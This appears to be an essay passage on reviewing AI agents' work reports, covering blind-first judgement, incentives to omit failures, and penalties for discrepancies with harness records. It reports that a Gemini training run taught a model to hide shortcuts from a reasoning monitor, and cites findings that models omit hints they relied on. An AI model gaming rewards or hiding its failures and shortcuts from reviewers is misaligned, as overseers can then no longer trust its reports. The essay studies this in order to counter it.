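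A 2011 study by Itiel Dror and Greg Hampikian suggests how much context can affect experts' conclusions. They gave 17 analysts the DNA data from a real rape case without telling them about the case. The original analysts, who knew about it, had concluded that they could not exclude the suspect. Only one of the 17 agreed, while 12 excluded him and four found the data inconclusive. The study wasn't a controlled experiment, and some of the disagreement may have come from differences between laboratories.

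Stelmakh and colleagues suggest something similar for conferences, which could hide a paper's earlier rejections until reviewers have formed an opinion. For the payment repair, it would work like this:

1. The engineer sees the task, the repaired code and every test result for that code, then writes down a decision and a level of confidence.
2. The software opens the discarded candidates and abandoned approaches.
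3. The engineer decides again and, if the decision has changed, names the entry that changed it.

An engineer would have good reason to change a decision after learning that candidate 4 charged twice when two requests arrived together and that this code handles them in the same way. If the engineer has already checked the code thoroughly, learning only that the agent took six tries would be a poor reason to change the decision.

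The method fails when the history is the evidence. If the first step showed only the last test run, the engineer might write "accept" and then defend that decision after seeing the two failures. So the first step has to include all three runs and the changed timeout setting.

This approach suits data analysis less well. The experiment with opposing personas showed that reviewers can't detect a biased choice among analyses by inspecting only one, so a first judgement of that analysis would be of little use.

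Writing down a first judgement doesn't stop later information from swaying people. Stelmakh and colleagues describe an experiment in which medical researchers scored grant applications and then saw random scores presented as other reviewers' scores. About 47% changed their own scores, almost always towards the ones they had seen. They may have been trying to reach a consensus, as grant reviewers usually do. But if the first score is recorded, someone can at least see the change and ask about it.

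The method also takes time. If it adds ten minutes to each review, an engineer with 12 handovers a day loses two hours, and a rushed engineer will probably write the first judgement carelessly. The method makes most sense for work where a wrong decision would be expensive, such as changes to a payment system.

### What happens when disclosure is punished

Reviewers' reactions can also make agents less candid. If a developer trains a model on which handovers people accepted, and people accept handovers less often when they mention failures, the training rewards leaving failures out.

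Google found a related effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended) mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the model's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026).

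| Measure | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Shortcut-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring only the wording of the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

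In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. But this was one small run with a non-production model.

It is also only an analogy for work reports. The model wrote its reasoning while working, whereas a work report is a message to a reviewer. The penalty was for cheating, and most failed attempts are honest work. An engineer who rejects a repair also doesn't change the model unless a developer later trains on that decision. But developers routinely train models on their final messages, so any pressure to leave failures out could act on work reports more directly than it did on the reasoning in Google's run.

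Models also leave things out when nobody penalises disclosure. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. According to Exame, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Removing penalties would therefore not be enough to make reports complete.

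### Penalising discrepancies instead of failures

Asking reviewers to be more forgiving wouldn't solve the problem, because they are sometimes right to mark work down for failed attempts, and an agent that can hide its failures will still get more work accepted.

A simple calculation shows what would make disclosure pay. Let a be the chance that a reviewer accepts the work when the report hides its failures, d the chance when the report discloses them, and q the chance that a check exposes the omission and the reviewer rejects the work. Let P be an extra penalty for the omission, measured in acceptances. Disclosure pays better on average when

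P > ((1 − q)·a − d) / q

Suppose a is 90% and d is 60%. If spot checks expose 5% of omissions, the penalty has to be worth more than five acceptances. If they expose 20%, a penalty worth just over 0.6 of an acceptance is enough. If they expose more than a third, the agent does better by disclosing even with no extra penalty.

If the harness counts failed test runs, the reviewer sees them whatever the agent writes in its report. The developer can then penalise the agent for contradicting or omitting something on the harness's record, but not for the failures themselves.

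US aviation has had a similar rule since the 1970s. Pilots who report their own unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. NASA collects the reports, so they don't go straight to the regulator that imposes penalties. A developer could likewise show disclosed failures to the reviewer but keep them out of the score used for training.

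Each of these measures has limits. The harness can't count an idea the agent dropped without running anything. If developers rank agents by how few failures the harness records, an agent that tests its work less will look better. Penalties for omissions need a fixed list of what the agent must report. Without one, the agent's safest course is to report everything, which would leave the engineer with something close to the full log again.

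The comparison can be wrong. In Yang and colleagues' test, 91% of the detector's alarms were correct, so about one penalty in eleven would be undeserved. Training against such a detector could also teach an agent to write sentences too vague to contradict, such as "I tested the repair". Thezvi's post *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes a passage from the safety report of the same name, which says Google avoids using its monitors' output as a training signal for a similar reason. Comparing exact entries, such as "failed, failed, passed" in the agent's report and in the harness's record, leaves less room for vagueness. There doesn't seem to be any published test of whether such penalties make agents' work reports more candid.
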